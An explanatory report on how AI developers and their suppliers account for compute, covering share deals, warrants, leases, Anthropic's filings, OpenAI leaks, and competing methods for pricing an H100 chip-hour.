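Whether two contracts form a package depends on what the negotiators intended. The evidence on whether suppliers linked their investments to their cloud contracts is mixed, and an auditor could reasonably favor either side. The condition about dependent payments is less open to dispute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a quarterly report in which Amazon describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, so the financing depends directly on performance under the compute contract.

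Even contracts that clearly belong together may need no adjustment. If AMD buys Anthropic stock at fair value, the compute cost is the same whether the stock purchase and the chip sale are accounted for together or separately. Protos' *Inside AMD and Anthropic's 'chips for shares' deal* suggests that a sceptic could call the stock purchase a de facto rebate on the chips, but that is only right if AMD pays more than fair value for the stock.

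Valuing the shares is therefore usually the harder judgement. In the example, valuing them 10% lower would give a compute cost of $83 million, and valuing them 10% higher would give $107 million. The potential error grows with the size of the investment. If the supplier had invested $1 billion alongside the same compute contract, a 10% error in valuing the shares would exceed the entire compute bill.

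The price that unrelated investors pay in the same funding round is good evidence of what a supplier's shares are worth, if those investors get the same kind of share. Anthropic's suppliers mostly hold its Class N stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this stock as identical to the public Class A stock except in voting and conversion rights, so the public price is a close guide to its value. There was no comparable price for the convertible notes of 2023.

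The developer's accountants have less explicit guidance than the supplier's. ASC 705-20 covers how a buyer accounts for what it receives from a vendor, but it lacks a test as detailed as the supplier's for combining a compute purchase with a sale of the buyer's own shares. The two companies' auditors could therefore use different estimates of the share price and approve revenue of $95 million for the supplier but a cost of $75 million for the developer.

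### The supplier's stake after signing

A supplier that owns part of a developer has to record how that investment performs. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI. A company normally uses this method when it has significant influence over another business but doesn't control it, and US rules presume such influence at 20% of the votes. The company records the investment at cost, then adds its share of the business's profits or subtracts its share of the losses. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's results in "other income (expense), net", separately from its cloud revenue, according to a Microsoft filing quoted in *Microsoft starts talking about OpenAI* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2025).

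If OpenAI spends $100 million on Azure and Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, roughly its actual stake, Microsoft reports the full $100 million as revenue. The spending also reduces OpenAI's result by $100 million, so Microsoft records $27 million less in other income. Microsoft's cloud revenue therefore doesn't show that it bears part of OpenAI's cost. An investor must remove profit on goods that the other company still holds, but this hardly affects compute because OpenAI uses up chip-hours as it receives them.

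The equity method can also produce a gain for the supplier when others invest in the developer. For example, a supplier might own 40% of a developer with net assets of $100 million and carry the stake at $40 million. If new investors put in $300 million and dilute the supplier to 30%, its share of the developer's $400 million in net assets is $120 million. The supplier books an $80 million gain without selling any shares.

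Microsoft had a gain of this kind after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* reports $5.9 billion of net gains over the nine months to March 2026, mostly from dilution, after a $2.7 billion net loss in the same period a year earlier. The article is wrong to describe Microsoft as marking its stake up to OpenAI's latest valuation, because the equity method doesn't work that way. Microsoft estimated the stake's value at about $135 billion in October 2025, when it had paid in $11.6 billion, but it doesn't raise the recorded investment to that estimate.

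Changes in Anthropic's valuation affect Amazon's accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing its holdings after a funding round. Cape Fear Advisors expected Anthropic to record a matching $12.3 billion charge. That reasoning works for convertible notes that Anthropic revalues. But Amazon attributed the gain mainly to preferred stock, which the issuing company normally leaves at its original value if it counts the stock as equity.

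These gains don't change the recorded price of a chip-hour, but a supplier might accept a low price because a single quarter's gain on the shares can exceed any plausible loss on the compute.

### Which suppliers count as related parties?

Under ASC 850, companies must disclose significant dealings with related parties, such as owners or other businesses that can influence their decisions. The notes to the accounts must describe the relationship, the transactions and their dollar amounts. The company can't claim that the terms match those between independent parties unless it can substantiate the claim. For a developer's compute costs, this disclosure would help readers see that the contract price may not be a market price.

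A supplier can invest billions and still fall outside the ownership test, which covers holders of more than 10% of the votes. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, but Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The disclosure rule for US prospectuses is also based on voting shares, with a 5% threshold.

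Amazon could still qualify as a related party through significant influence. The equity method rules list signs of such influence, including large transactions between the companies and dependence on the investor's technology, and Anthropic's relationship with Amazon has both. But Amazon has no vote or board seat, which is evidence that it can't direct Anthropic's decisions. Reasonable accountants could disagree, so the absence of a related-party note would not show that a supplier charged market prices.

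Even a full disclosure would not show what the developer paid per chip-hour, because the rule requires dollar amounts but not the number of chip-hours.

### Warrants from the supplier

The warrant AMD gave OpenAI is another incentive to a customer, so AMD has to deduct its value from revenue. FASB (2025) says such warrants often vest, or become usable, once the customer buys a set amount. Deloitte's *14.3 Scope* explains that the supplier measures the warrant under the rules for share-based payments, which fix its value on the day it is granted, so later changes in the share price don't alter the deduction.

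The supplier also has to estimate how much of the warrant the customer will fail to earn, according to Deloitte's *14.6 Subsequent Measurement and Presentation*. If AMD expects OpenAI to take fewer chips, it deducts less in total. For share-price targets, the supplier instead includes the chance of missing them in the warrant's initial value, so it can deduct the cost of a warrant that OpenAI never gets to use.

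According to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*, AMD recorded a non-cash charge of $1.07 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for its warrants to OpenAI and Meta. Shipments under the two agreements were only beginning to increase at the time.

The treatment is less certain for the developer. PwC describes ASC 705-20 as covering cash, credits and other incentives that reduce what the customer owes. A warrant does not change the invoice, so a developer that subtracts the warrant's value from the cost of the chips is applying the rule by analogy.

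Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of chips and receives a warrant worth $100 million at signing and $300 million when it vests. The supplier reports revenue of $900 million. The developer could value the warrant at signing, recording the chips at $900 million and the warrant's later $200 million rise as an investment gain, or it could value the warrant at vesting and record the chips at $700 million. If it writes the chips off evenly over five years, its annual compute cost is $180 million in the first case and $140 million in the second, or $200 million if it leaves the warrant out of the chip price.

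The result may change again if the developer rents the chips from a cloud company that bought them from AMD. The supplier's rule also covers incentives that a supplier gives to its customer's customers, so AMD would still deduct the warrant from revenue. But the cloud company would not have given the developer a discount, so the developer could reasonably leave its compute cost at the invoice price.

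Accounting rules give even less guidance for suppliers that lease out chips instead of selling them. Deloitte notes that FASB's earlier changes on share-based sales incentives don't directly address shares that a lessor gives to a lessee.

### Cloud services and leases

A developer can report different compute costs for identical chips depending on whether it uses them under a cloud contract or a lease. Under ASC 842, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time. Control means that the customer receives substantially all the economic benefit of the asset and decides how to use it. If the supplier can freely swap the machines for others and would gain from doing so, there is no identified asset and the contract is a service.

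Ordinary cloud capacity is usually treated as a service, because the provider decides which machines run a customer's work. A data centre built for one developer is harder to classify. Mint describes Amazon's Rainier campus as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. The arrangement could be a lease if Anthropic also decides how to use the machines and Amazon can't easily replace them. But Anthropic presents its $110 billion commitment to Amazon as a minimum purchase. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's minimum purchases totalled about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, excluding equipment leases such as Broadcom's.

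The developer records the whole fee for a cloud service as an operating cost. Anthropic recognises its compute expenses as the capacity becomes available, so the cost includes hours when chips sit idle. Any payment for falling short of a minimum commitment would add cost without adding chip-hours.

For a lease longer than a year, the developer puts an asset and a debt on its balance sheet, both based on the present value of the payments. If it is an operating lease, the developer usually records an equal cost each year, much as with a cloud contract. If it is a finance lease, which resembles buying the equipment with a loan, the developer writes off the asset and records interest on the debt separately. A lease is a finance lease if, for example, it covers most of the equipment's remaining life. Companies often write off AI chips over five or six years, so a five-year lease of new chips is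 probably a finance lease.

Five annual lease payments of $100 million, each made at the end of the year, have a present value of about $389 million at a 9% interest rate. Under a finance lease, the developer writes off about $78 million a year and records a total of $111 million in interest over the five years, including $35 million in the first. Under a cloud contract with the same payments, it records $100 million of compute cost every year. The finance lease therefore lowers the reported compute cost by 22%, although the chips and the cash payments are the same.

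Tom's Hardware gives the rent on Anthropic's Broadcom leases as about $161.2 billion "excluding interest", which suggests that Anthropic will record interest as a further cost outside the compute figure.

### Notes in place of rent

Anthropic can pay part of the rent on its Broadcom chips with interest-bearing notes. According to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, the notes could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease commitment. Anthropic did not expect to issue any before its public offering, so their effect on its accounts is mostly still to come.

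When Anthropic pays $100 million of rent with a note, its lease debt falls by $100 million and its notes payable rise by the same amount. The recorded cost of using the chips stays the same. At 9%, the note accrues about $56 million of interest over five years, an expense that companies report below their operating result. Someone looking only at compute costs would think Anthropic had paid the rent in cash.

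Shareholders bear more of the cost if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. The 13% rate then applies, and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports in its summary of Fortune's reporting. After five years on those terms, the $190 million owed for $100 million of rent would convert into shares worth about $223 million, made up of the original rent, $90 million of interest and $33 million from the discount on the shares. Part of the increase is not a real extra cost, because a lender deserves some return for waiting five years and taking a risk.

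The accounting for the $33 million depends on how Anthropic measures the notes. If it carries them at fair value, it records a loss as they become more valuable. If it carries them at the amount owed, conversion moves the debt into equity, and existing shareholders bear the discount through a smaller stake. In both cases, the $33 million is not part of the compute cost.

However, an unusual interest rate can change the compute cost itself. Under ASC 835-30, a company that pays for goods or services with a note generally uses the stated rate, unless that rate is unreasonable or the note's face amount is far from the cash price. For example, a company might pay for compute with a $100 million note at 9% when another lender would charge 12%. If the accountants judged 9% to be unreasonably low, the company would record the note's present value, about $86 million, as rent and the other $14 million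 as interest. If they accepted 9%, the rent would stay at $100 million.

Anthropic records losses on its older convertible notes separately from compute, and these losses can be much larger than its compute spending. In 2025, it recorded $34.3 billion of losses from the rising value of such notes and similar instruments, as Hindustan Times reports, compared with $7.33 billion of compute and infrastructure spending. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the charge for 2026 at $94.3 billion. These losses mostly reflect the rise in Anthropic's valuation after it issued the notes, so adding them to compute spending would greatly overstate what the chips cost.

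## What do filings and leaks reveal about what developers pay for compute?

Anthropic's filings are the best public evidence of what a frontier developer spends on compute, but they give almost no prices per chip-hour. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so its figures come from leaks, press reports and old tax returns. Auditors check a company's annual accounts before it can sell shares to the US public, but Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are unaudited. A leaked document may be genuine but incomplete, and an outsider's estimate depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

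### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic amended its October prospectus three times before pricing its shares above the target range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The final prospectus, filed after pricing, normally adds the price and number of shares but no new financial statements, so the amendments should already contain Anthropic's compute figures.

The best-supported figure is the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025. A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, and Rijo lists consents from two auditors among the exhibits. The $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 is less well supported, because companies rarely pay for a full audit of interim accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a note that describes the later nine-month accounts as unaudited.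 The interim figures still deserve some trust, because investors can sue over a material misstatement in a prospectus.

A clean audit confirms that Anthropic recorded its contracts correctly, but not that an unrelated customer would have paid the same price for the chips.

Compute spending is also growing so fast that half-year totals hide large changes between quarters. Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. With revenue of $11.56 billion, that implies compute spending of about $5.6 billion, roughly 64% more than the $3.4 billion implied for the previous quarter. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from additional chip-hours and how much came from higher prices.

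### The cost of serving customers

The 27% upper limit on the share of compute that serves customers comes from Anthropic's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. This was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.02 billion a year earlier, when the limit was 44%. The true shares may be lower, presumably because cost of revenue can include items other than compute. To reach the $5.93 billion left for training, research (including safety research) and internal use, Tom's Hardware also subtracted up to $640 million for free use of Claude. The $5.93 billion is therefore an outsider's estimate, though it is based on totals from filings.

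On these figures, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents.

All of this depends on how Anthropic divides its compute bill. It runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it splits the cost. The split depends partly on how it allocates the cost of idle machines. Suppose a developer pays $100 million for 100 million chip-hours, of which customers use 30 million, researchers use 50 million, and 20 million go unused. If the developer spreads the idle time in proportion to use, research costs $62.5 million. If it charges all idle time to serving customers, on the grounds that it keeps spare machines for busy periods, the same research costs $50 million. If it charges all idle time to research, the figure is $70 million.

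Moving a tenth of Anthropic's first-half compute bill from research to serving would cut its margin after serving costs from 85% to about 80%, and the estimate for training, research and internal use by about 15%. A company about to sell shares has some reason to count more of its compute as research, because that raises the margin. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its method for this reason, and its auditors would have reviewed it for the annual accounts. But a reader can't rule out an error of this size in either direction.

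The margin also partly reflects Anthropic's shortage of compute, which held serving costs down, as Tom's Hardware points out.

### Why the $72.4 billion charge is not a compute cost

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, nine times its compute bill. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

As in 2025, the cause was Anthropic's rising valuation. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss because the notes are debts. Suppose a supplier holds a $100 million note that it can exchange for 10 million of a developer's shares, worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the note is worth $500 million and the developer records a $400 million loss, regardless of how much compute it used.

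Amazon holds some of the notes, but only the value of their conversion terms at signing could count as a hidden payment for its compute. The part of the loss that came from the later increase in the notes' value does not count, because a lender that had never sold Anthropic any compute would have earned that increase too.

Anthropic has recorded a charge like this every year since 2023, although Muppidi and Hirsch call this one "one-time". The earlier charges were $1 billion, $5.4 billion and $34.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times. The charges will stop once the holders convert their notes into shares, and thezvi thinks readers should treat the notes as already converted.

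### Hidden prices and expensive short-term compute

Outsiders can't calculate an average price from Anthropic's compute bill because Anthropic doesn't publish how many chip-hours it bought. It discloses the types of chip it uses, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, but not how much it uses each. The detailed list of contracts in Tom's Hardware covers amounts, terms and exit rights, and it includes no discount, credit balance or special price for a related party. This is weak evidence that no such concession exists, because one would most likely appear in the exhibits, where Anthropic redacted the unit prices.

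Cape Fear Advisors found that the two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals, so the filings don't show what developers pay under either one.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute at a premium, nearly as much as its entire compute bill for the previous quarter. According to Rijo, Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on this spending and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

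Anthropic doesn't give the size of the premium. If short-term compute cost just 13% more than multiyear compute, the extra cost would have been about $575 million, slightly more than the operating loss.

The premium also makes the cost of research harder to interpret. For example, a developer might buy 100 million chip-hours at $2 under long contracts and 50 million at $5 on short notice, an average of $3. If its researchers use 60 million chip-hours, the research costs $180 million at the average price. If the developer reasons that it bought the $5 hours only to serve customers, it would price the same research at $2 an hour, or $120 million.

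### Does SpaceX's monthly fee give a price per chip-hour?

SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's xAI and its data centres, disclosed the price of a compute contract with Anthropic in its share-sale prospectus. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity was growing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic also confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

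*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the final version of SpaceX's prospectus put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. A month has about 730 hours, so the monthly fee bought roughly 237 million chip-hours at $5.27 each. *SpaceX* (robonomics) makes a similar calculation and gets about $5 per chip-hour.

This estimate is sensitive to the number of chips. When Anthropic announced the deal in May, it mentioned only the Colossus 1 data centre, with over 220,000 GPUs. Dividing the full fee by that number gives about $7.80.

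The $5.27 average also combines chips of very different value. robonomics assumes that Anthropic rented 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100 and H200 chips and about 125,000 newer ones. To reach the full fee, the newer chips would have to cost about $9.70 an hour if the older ones cost $2.50, or $7.30 if the older ones cost $4. The fee alone doesn't show which split is closer, so $5.27 may not be the price of any of the chips.

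Google's deal with SpaceX is similarly hard to interpret. Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per chip-hour, more than twice Anthropic's average. Google may be getting newer chips or more services, or Anthropic may have negotiated a much better price, but we can't tell which from the totals.

Anthropic and SpaceX have since expanded their agreement, and the fee will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Because the larger fee covers additional capacity, dividing it by the old count of 325,000 GPUs would overstate the price, at about $13 per chip-hour. Without a new chip count, only the June terms give a price per chip-hour.

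For those terms, $5.27 is probably closer to a market price than anything in Anthropic's contracts with Amazon or Google. SpaceX was not among the suppliers that bought Anthropic's stock alongside the public offering. It also told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was scarce, so it had little reason to accept a low price.

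SpaceX may also have supplied most of the expensive short-term compute. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter. That is almost exactly the $5.0 billion Anthropic reported for short-term commitments. Neither company has linked the two figures, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, Anthropic's multiyear contracts cost noticeably less than its SpaceX contract for comparable chips, and the price of about $5 is a ceiling on what it pays under them. The ceiling is rough because there is no agreed way to compare an hour on a Trainium chip or a TPU with an hour on an Nvidia GPU.

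### Leaks that the filing can check

A year before Anthropic's filing, Ed Zitron, a technology writer and critic of the AI industry's finances, published what he said Anthropic had spent on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS). OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes his total of $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which excludes anything Anthropic paid Google. Outsiders had no good way to check the figure at the time.

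Zitron's leaked monthly figures for Anthropic's Amazon bill can now be checked against the filing. They add up to about $610 million for the first quarter of 2025 and $830 million for the second. The filed half-year totals and growth rates imply that Anthropic's total compute spending in those quarters was about $940 million and $1.39 billion. Amazon's share would then be 65% and 60%, which is plausible for a developer with Amazon as its main supplier and Google as its second. If the leaked figures had been far too high, they would have exceeded the total.

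The comparison doesn't verify every monthly figure, and a supplier's bill can differ from the expense a developer records in the same month. But Zitron's figures now deserve more trust than an ordinary leak. The estimate he used for Anthropic's revenue over the nine months, $2.55 billion, was also very close to the filed figures, which add up to $2.54 billion.

Zitron's prediction was much less accurate. He argued that the gap between Anthropic's revenue and its cloud spending would widen as the company grew. Anthropic did spend twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025, but a year later its revenue was nearly twice its compute bill.

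A more recent leak was accurate but easy to misread. Before Anthropic published its third-quarter results, Bloomberg reported revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, figures that thezvi repeats. The filed revenue was $16.96 billion, within 1% of the leaked figure. But the adjusted margin excluded some costs, and with those included, Anthropic made an operating loss. The $2.0 billion for donation matching would explain most of the difference. Leaked compute figures can mislead in the same way when it's unclear which costs they exclude.

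### OpenAI's reported rate

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, according to Tom's Hardware, so the public can't yet read its accounts. The best-known figure for what it pays for compute comes from The Information, a technology news site. In July 2024 the site reported that Microsoft charged OpenAI about $1.30 an hour for an A100, an Nvidia chip released in 2020, and that this was well below Azure's normal rates.

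The same report put OpenAI's capacity for running its models at the equivalent of 350,000 A100 servers, and the cost at nearly $4 billion for the year. These figures are consistent with the rate of $1.30 an hour, at which 350,000 units running all year would cost $3.99 billion. "Server" here almost certainly means a single chip. An A100 server usually holds eight chips, and $1.30 for all eight would be about 16 cents per chip-hour, probably too little to pay for the hardware.

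The close agreement doesn't make the rate more reliable, because someone may have calculated one of the three figures from the other two. "Equivalent" also suggests that the count converts newer chips into A100s, so $1.30 may be an average rather than a price OpenAI was actually charged. The rate is too old to use for OpenAI's compute today, because the company has since moved to newer chips and signed a new agreement with Microsoft.

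### Later leaks about OpenAI

In November 2025 Zitron published leaked figures for OpenAI's spending on Azure for inference (running trained models). They came to about $3.8 billion for 2024 and $8.7 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 figure is close to The Information's forecast of nearly $4 billion.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, which draws on press reports, is quite different. It put OpenAI's total compute spending at about $7 billion, with roughly $5 billion for research and development and only $2 billion for inference. Both could be right if "inference" means something different in each. Researchers also run trained models, for example to generate training data or test a model's behaviour. A cloud bill might list all of that as inference, while Epoch AI would count it as research. Much safety work consists of running models, so a large part of it could fall into either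 category, depending on the definition.

An anonymous source told TechCrunch that OpenAI paid for training mostly with credits from Microsoft's investment, and for inference largely in cash. This is only one person's account, but it is more direct than anything in the public documents about how much of Microsoft's funding took the form of credits. If it is right, the dollar cost of OpenAI's training experiments, including those for safety, depended heavily on the price at which Microsoft deducted the credits. That price would have had much less effect on the cost of serving ChatGPT users.

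### OpenAI's early tax returns

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to file a public annual tax return, Form 990. Its return for 2017 showed $7.9 million for cloud computing, a little over a quarter of its expenses. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, which makes it better evidence than a leak, but the return itself is not audited. The returns became much less informative after 2019, when OpenAI moved most of its work into a for-profit subsidiary.

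They also leave out the value of gifts like the one Microsoft offered in 2016. Under the Form 990 instructions, nonprofits exclude donated services from both income and expenses, so a steep discount or a donation of computing time would normally not appear in the main figures. The $7.9 million could therefore have bought compute with a list price of $7.9 million or, on the terms of Microsoft's 2016 offer, about $47 million.

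## By which methods can an hour of compute be priced, and how far apart do they lie?

A dollar figure for compute is a number of chip-hours multiplied by a price per chip-hour. Developers keep the prices in their large contracts secret, so outsiders have to get the price from somewhere else. The five possible prices are the supplier's list price, the market rental price, the developer's own contract price, the supplier's cost, and the opportunity cost, which is the value of the hour's best alternative use.

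For Nvidia's H100, these prices ranged from about $1.60 to about $15 an hour in 2026. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but companies still rent it in large numbers, and its prices are unusually well documented.

### List price

The list-price method multiplies chip-hours by the supplier's published price for the same chip. It needs only a count of hours and a public price list, so others can reproduce the result. It works best for estimating what a small laboratory with no special deal would have paid for the same experiment.

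Even a single supplier has several list prices for one chip. In April 2026 Amazon's cloud, AWS, charged $55.04 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $6.88 per chip-hour, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*. Customers who committed to a year of spending paid $5.42 per chip-hour, or $4.33 if they also committed to one family of machines. AWS separately sells reserved blocks of time, which its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed in August 2026 at $5.19 per H100-hour in its US regions and $4.72 in London and Tokyo. By October the price was $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated).

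Large customers rarely pay list price. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, lists the H100 at $6.16 an hour but gives undisclosed discounts of up to 60%, according to CloudZero. The full discount would cut the price to $2.46.

A supplier can also change its list price without changing what existing customers pay. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, another AI cloud company, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026. If a developer with a fixed-price Nebius contract valued its research at list price, its reported spending would have risen by 17% that day, with no change in its bill or its experiments.

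### Market rental price

The market method uses what unrelated customers pay to rent comparable chips at the same time and for a similar term. It needs data on actual rentals, which are harder to find than price lists. Of the five methods, it comes closest to fair value, so it is the natural way to value compute a developer received in exchange for shares or favours.

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two samples cover different rentals, so the gap between them isn't a precise measure of the usual discount, but one would expect completed rentals to cost less than advertised ones if customers negotiate.

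Measures of completed rentals and market rates also disagree, and they change quickly. Ornn, a compute trading platform, put the H100 at $3.28 on 7 September, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The index that EconoTimes cites rose 4.6% in the 30 days from mid-September to reach $2.74, so it must have been at about $2.62 at the start of that period. Two reasonable measures taken within ten days of each other therefore differed by 25%. An average over the months when a developer used the chips is safer than the price on any single day.

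A quoted price also means little if nobody can rent at it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute, explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that cloud companies set a fixed price for on-demand chips and change it only occasionally, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price rises. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as "Sold Out" from February to April 2026.

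The public indices also mostly reflect smaller customers, which makes them harder to apply to frontier developers. SemiAnalysis reports that frontier developers dominate the market for four- and five-year deals, which cover clusters of tens of thousands of chips at negotiated prices. Nobody knows what each H100 would rent for if a developer tried to get 300,000 at once, and it could easily be more than $2.74 an hour.

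### Contract price

The contract price is the cash the developer paid under its own agreement, plus the value of anything else it gave for the compute, minus the value of anything the supplier gave back, divided by the chip-hours received. It is the best measure of what the developer spent, and the only one of the five methods whose result an auditor can tie to the company's accounts.

Outsiders rarely have the data for this. The closest public figure for the H100 is the $5.27 average from Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, but that average also covers newer, more expensive chips.

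Even someone who could read every contract would find that the price of an hour of compute depends heavily on each contract's length and signing date.

The length of a commitment affects the price most on public price lists. *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-8g*, an undated third-party copy of Google's prices, gives monthly rates for a machine with eight H100s. These work out to $11.06 per chip-hour without a commitment, $7.67 with a one-year commitment and $4.86 with a three-year one.

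The discount for a long commitment can be much smaller in negotiated prices. In October 2026 a Chinese provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month per H100 server for five years, only 3.4% less than the 87,000 yuan charged for a one-year lease elsewhere in China, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. Most of Google's discount probably removes a markup that large customers would not have paid anyway. While rents are rising, a supplier also has less reason to discount a long lease, which prevents it from raising the price later.

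The date of signing matters because contracts usually fix the price. AWS charges for a reserved block at the rate on the day of purchase, even if the block starts after the rate has changed. A one- or three-year Google Cloud commitment keeps the price set on the day it starts, according to the company's *Compute Engine*. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that AWS raised its reserved rate for a machine with eight H200s, the H100's successor, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in January 2026. By August the rate was $47.76.

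SemiAnalysis puts the typical price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, and $2.00 to $2.70 in March 2026. Using the middle of each range, a developer that signed in October 2025 was paying $1.70 an hour in June 2026, while one that signed in March was paying $2.35 for the same chip. The second developer would report 38% more spending for identical research only because it signed five months later.

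### Supplier cost, step by step

Supplier cost is what the owner spends to provide a chip-hour. It equals the total of hardware depreciation, energy and operating costs, divided by the number of chip-hours provided. It is the best measure of the real resources an experiment uses, and it suits developers that own their chips, because they pay no rent. Calculating it requires hardware prices, power data and an assumption about how long chips stay useful, which causes most of the difficulty.

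*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this method to models released up to the end of 2023, concentrating on those among the ten most compute-intensive at release. The calculation is easiest to follow for a single chip, the A100, which sold for about $15,000 in 2020.

The first step is to calculate the full purchase price. A complete server cost 1.66 times as much as the A100s inside it. The network connecting the servers makes up about 19% of the cost of a whole cluster. If the servers are the other 81%, the cluster costs 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.23, times as much as the servers alone, which matches the 23% that Cottier and colleagues add for networking. The A100's full price is then $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23, or about $30,600.

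Next they reduce that price for age. They assume that a chip loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve for the money, estimated at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

value at start of run = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since purchase)

After one year the A100 keeps 72% of its purchase price, or about $22,200.

A training run should bear only the value that the hardware loses while the run occupies it. Cottier and colleagues calculate this as:

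hardware cost of run = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

The A100 loses value at a yearly rate of 0.322 (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10), and a year has 8,760 hours, so one hour on the year-old chip costs about 82 cents. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million to buy, but by the same estimate the final training run used up only about $40 million, including energy.

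The last step is to add the cost of energy, which is the electricity price multiplied by the hours, the server's maximum power and the average share of that maximum it draws (75% for Nvidia chips), plus an allowance for cooling and other losses (10% at the largest cloud companies). A server with eight A100s draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour each chip uses about 5 cents of electricity an hour. This brings the total to about 87 cents.

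### How the results compare with cloud prices

Cottier and colleagues also priced the same training runs at historical cloud rental rates, by default the rate for a three-year commitment. These estimates were about twice as high on average as those from the first method. The two methods agree much better on growth, with costs rising by a factor of 2.4 a year under the first and 2.5 under the second. Either method can therefore show how quickly costs are rising, as long as the same one is used throughout.

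The choice of pricing method matters a lot for individual models. The recommended method for frontier models is supplier cost, because developers that own chips or have private deals don't pay public cloud prices.

Reported costs were available to check the estimates for only two models. BLOOM, an openly developed language model, used 1.16 million A100-hours in its final training run. The estimated cost was about $2 million at cloud prices and $0.8 to $0.9 million at supplier cost. Splitting the project's grant by energy use gives $1.2 million, which is closer to the lower estimate. For Meta's OPT-175B, the training log gives a cost of $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million at cloud prices and $0.7 million at supplier cost.

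These checks are weaker than they look because the reported costs may also be estimates, made by someone who had already picked a price. Meta used 992 A100s for OPT, so $2,500 an hour is about $2.50 per chip-hour, which looks more like a rental price than an owner's cost. The BLOOM team described its total as the "equivalent" of $2 to $5 million in cloud computing. The checks still suggest that the supplier-cost figures are somewhat low, which makes sense because those figures leave out the data centre building, its staff and the interest on money borrowed to buy the chips.

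The uncertainty is even larger for Google's own chips. Google doesn't sell the TPU v4, so Cottier and colleagues estimated its cost at $2,203 from manufacturing costs and $12,119 from the price of an equivalent GPU. They used the geometric mean, $5,176.

### What has changed since 2024

The steep write-off now looks wrong for older chips. The same formula puts the hardware cost of a six-year-old A100 at about 16 cents an hour, yet AWS was still charging $1.48 an hour for one in August 2026. A list price covers more than hardware, but a markup is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

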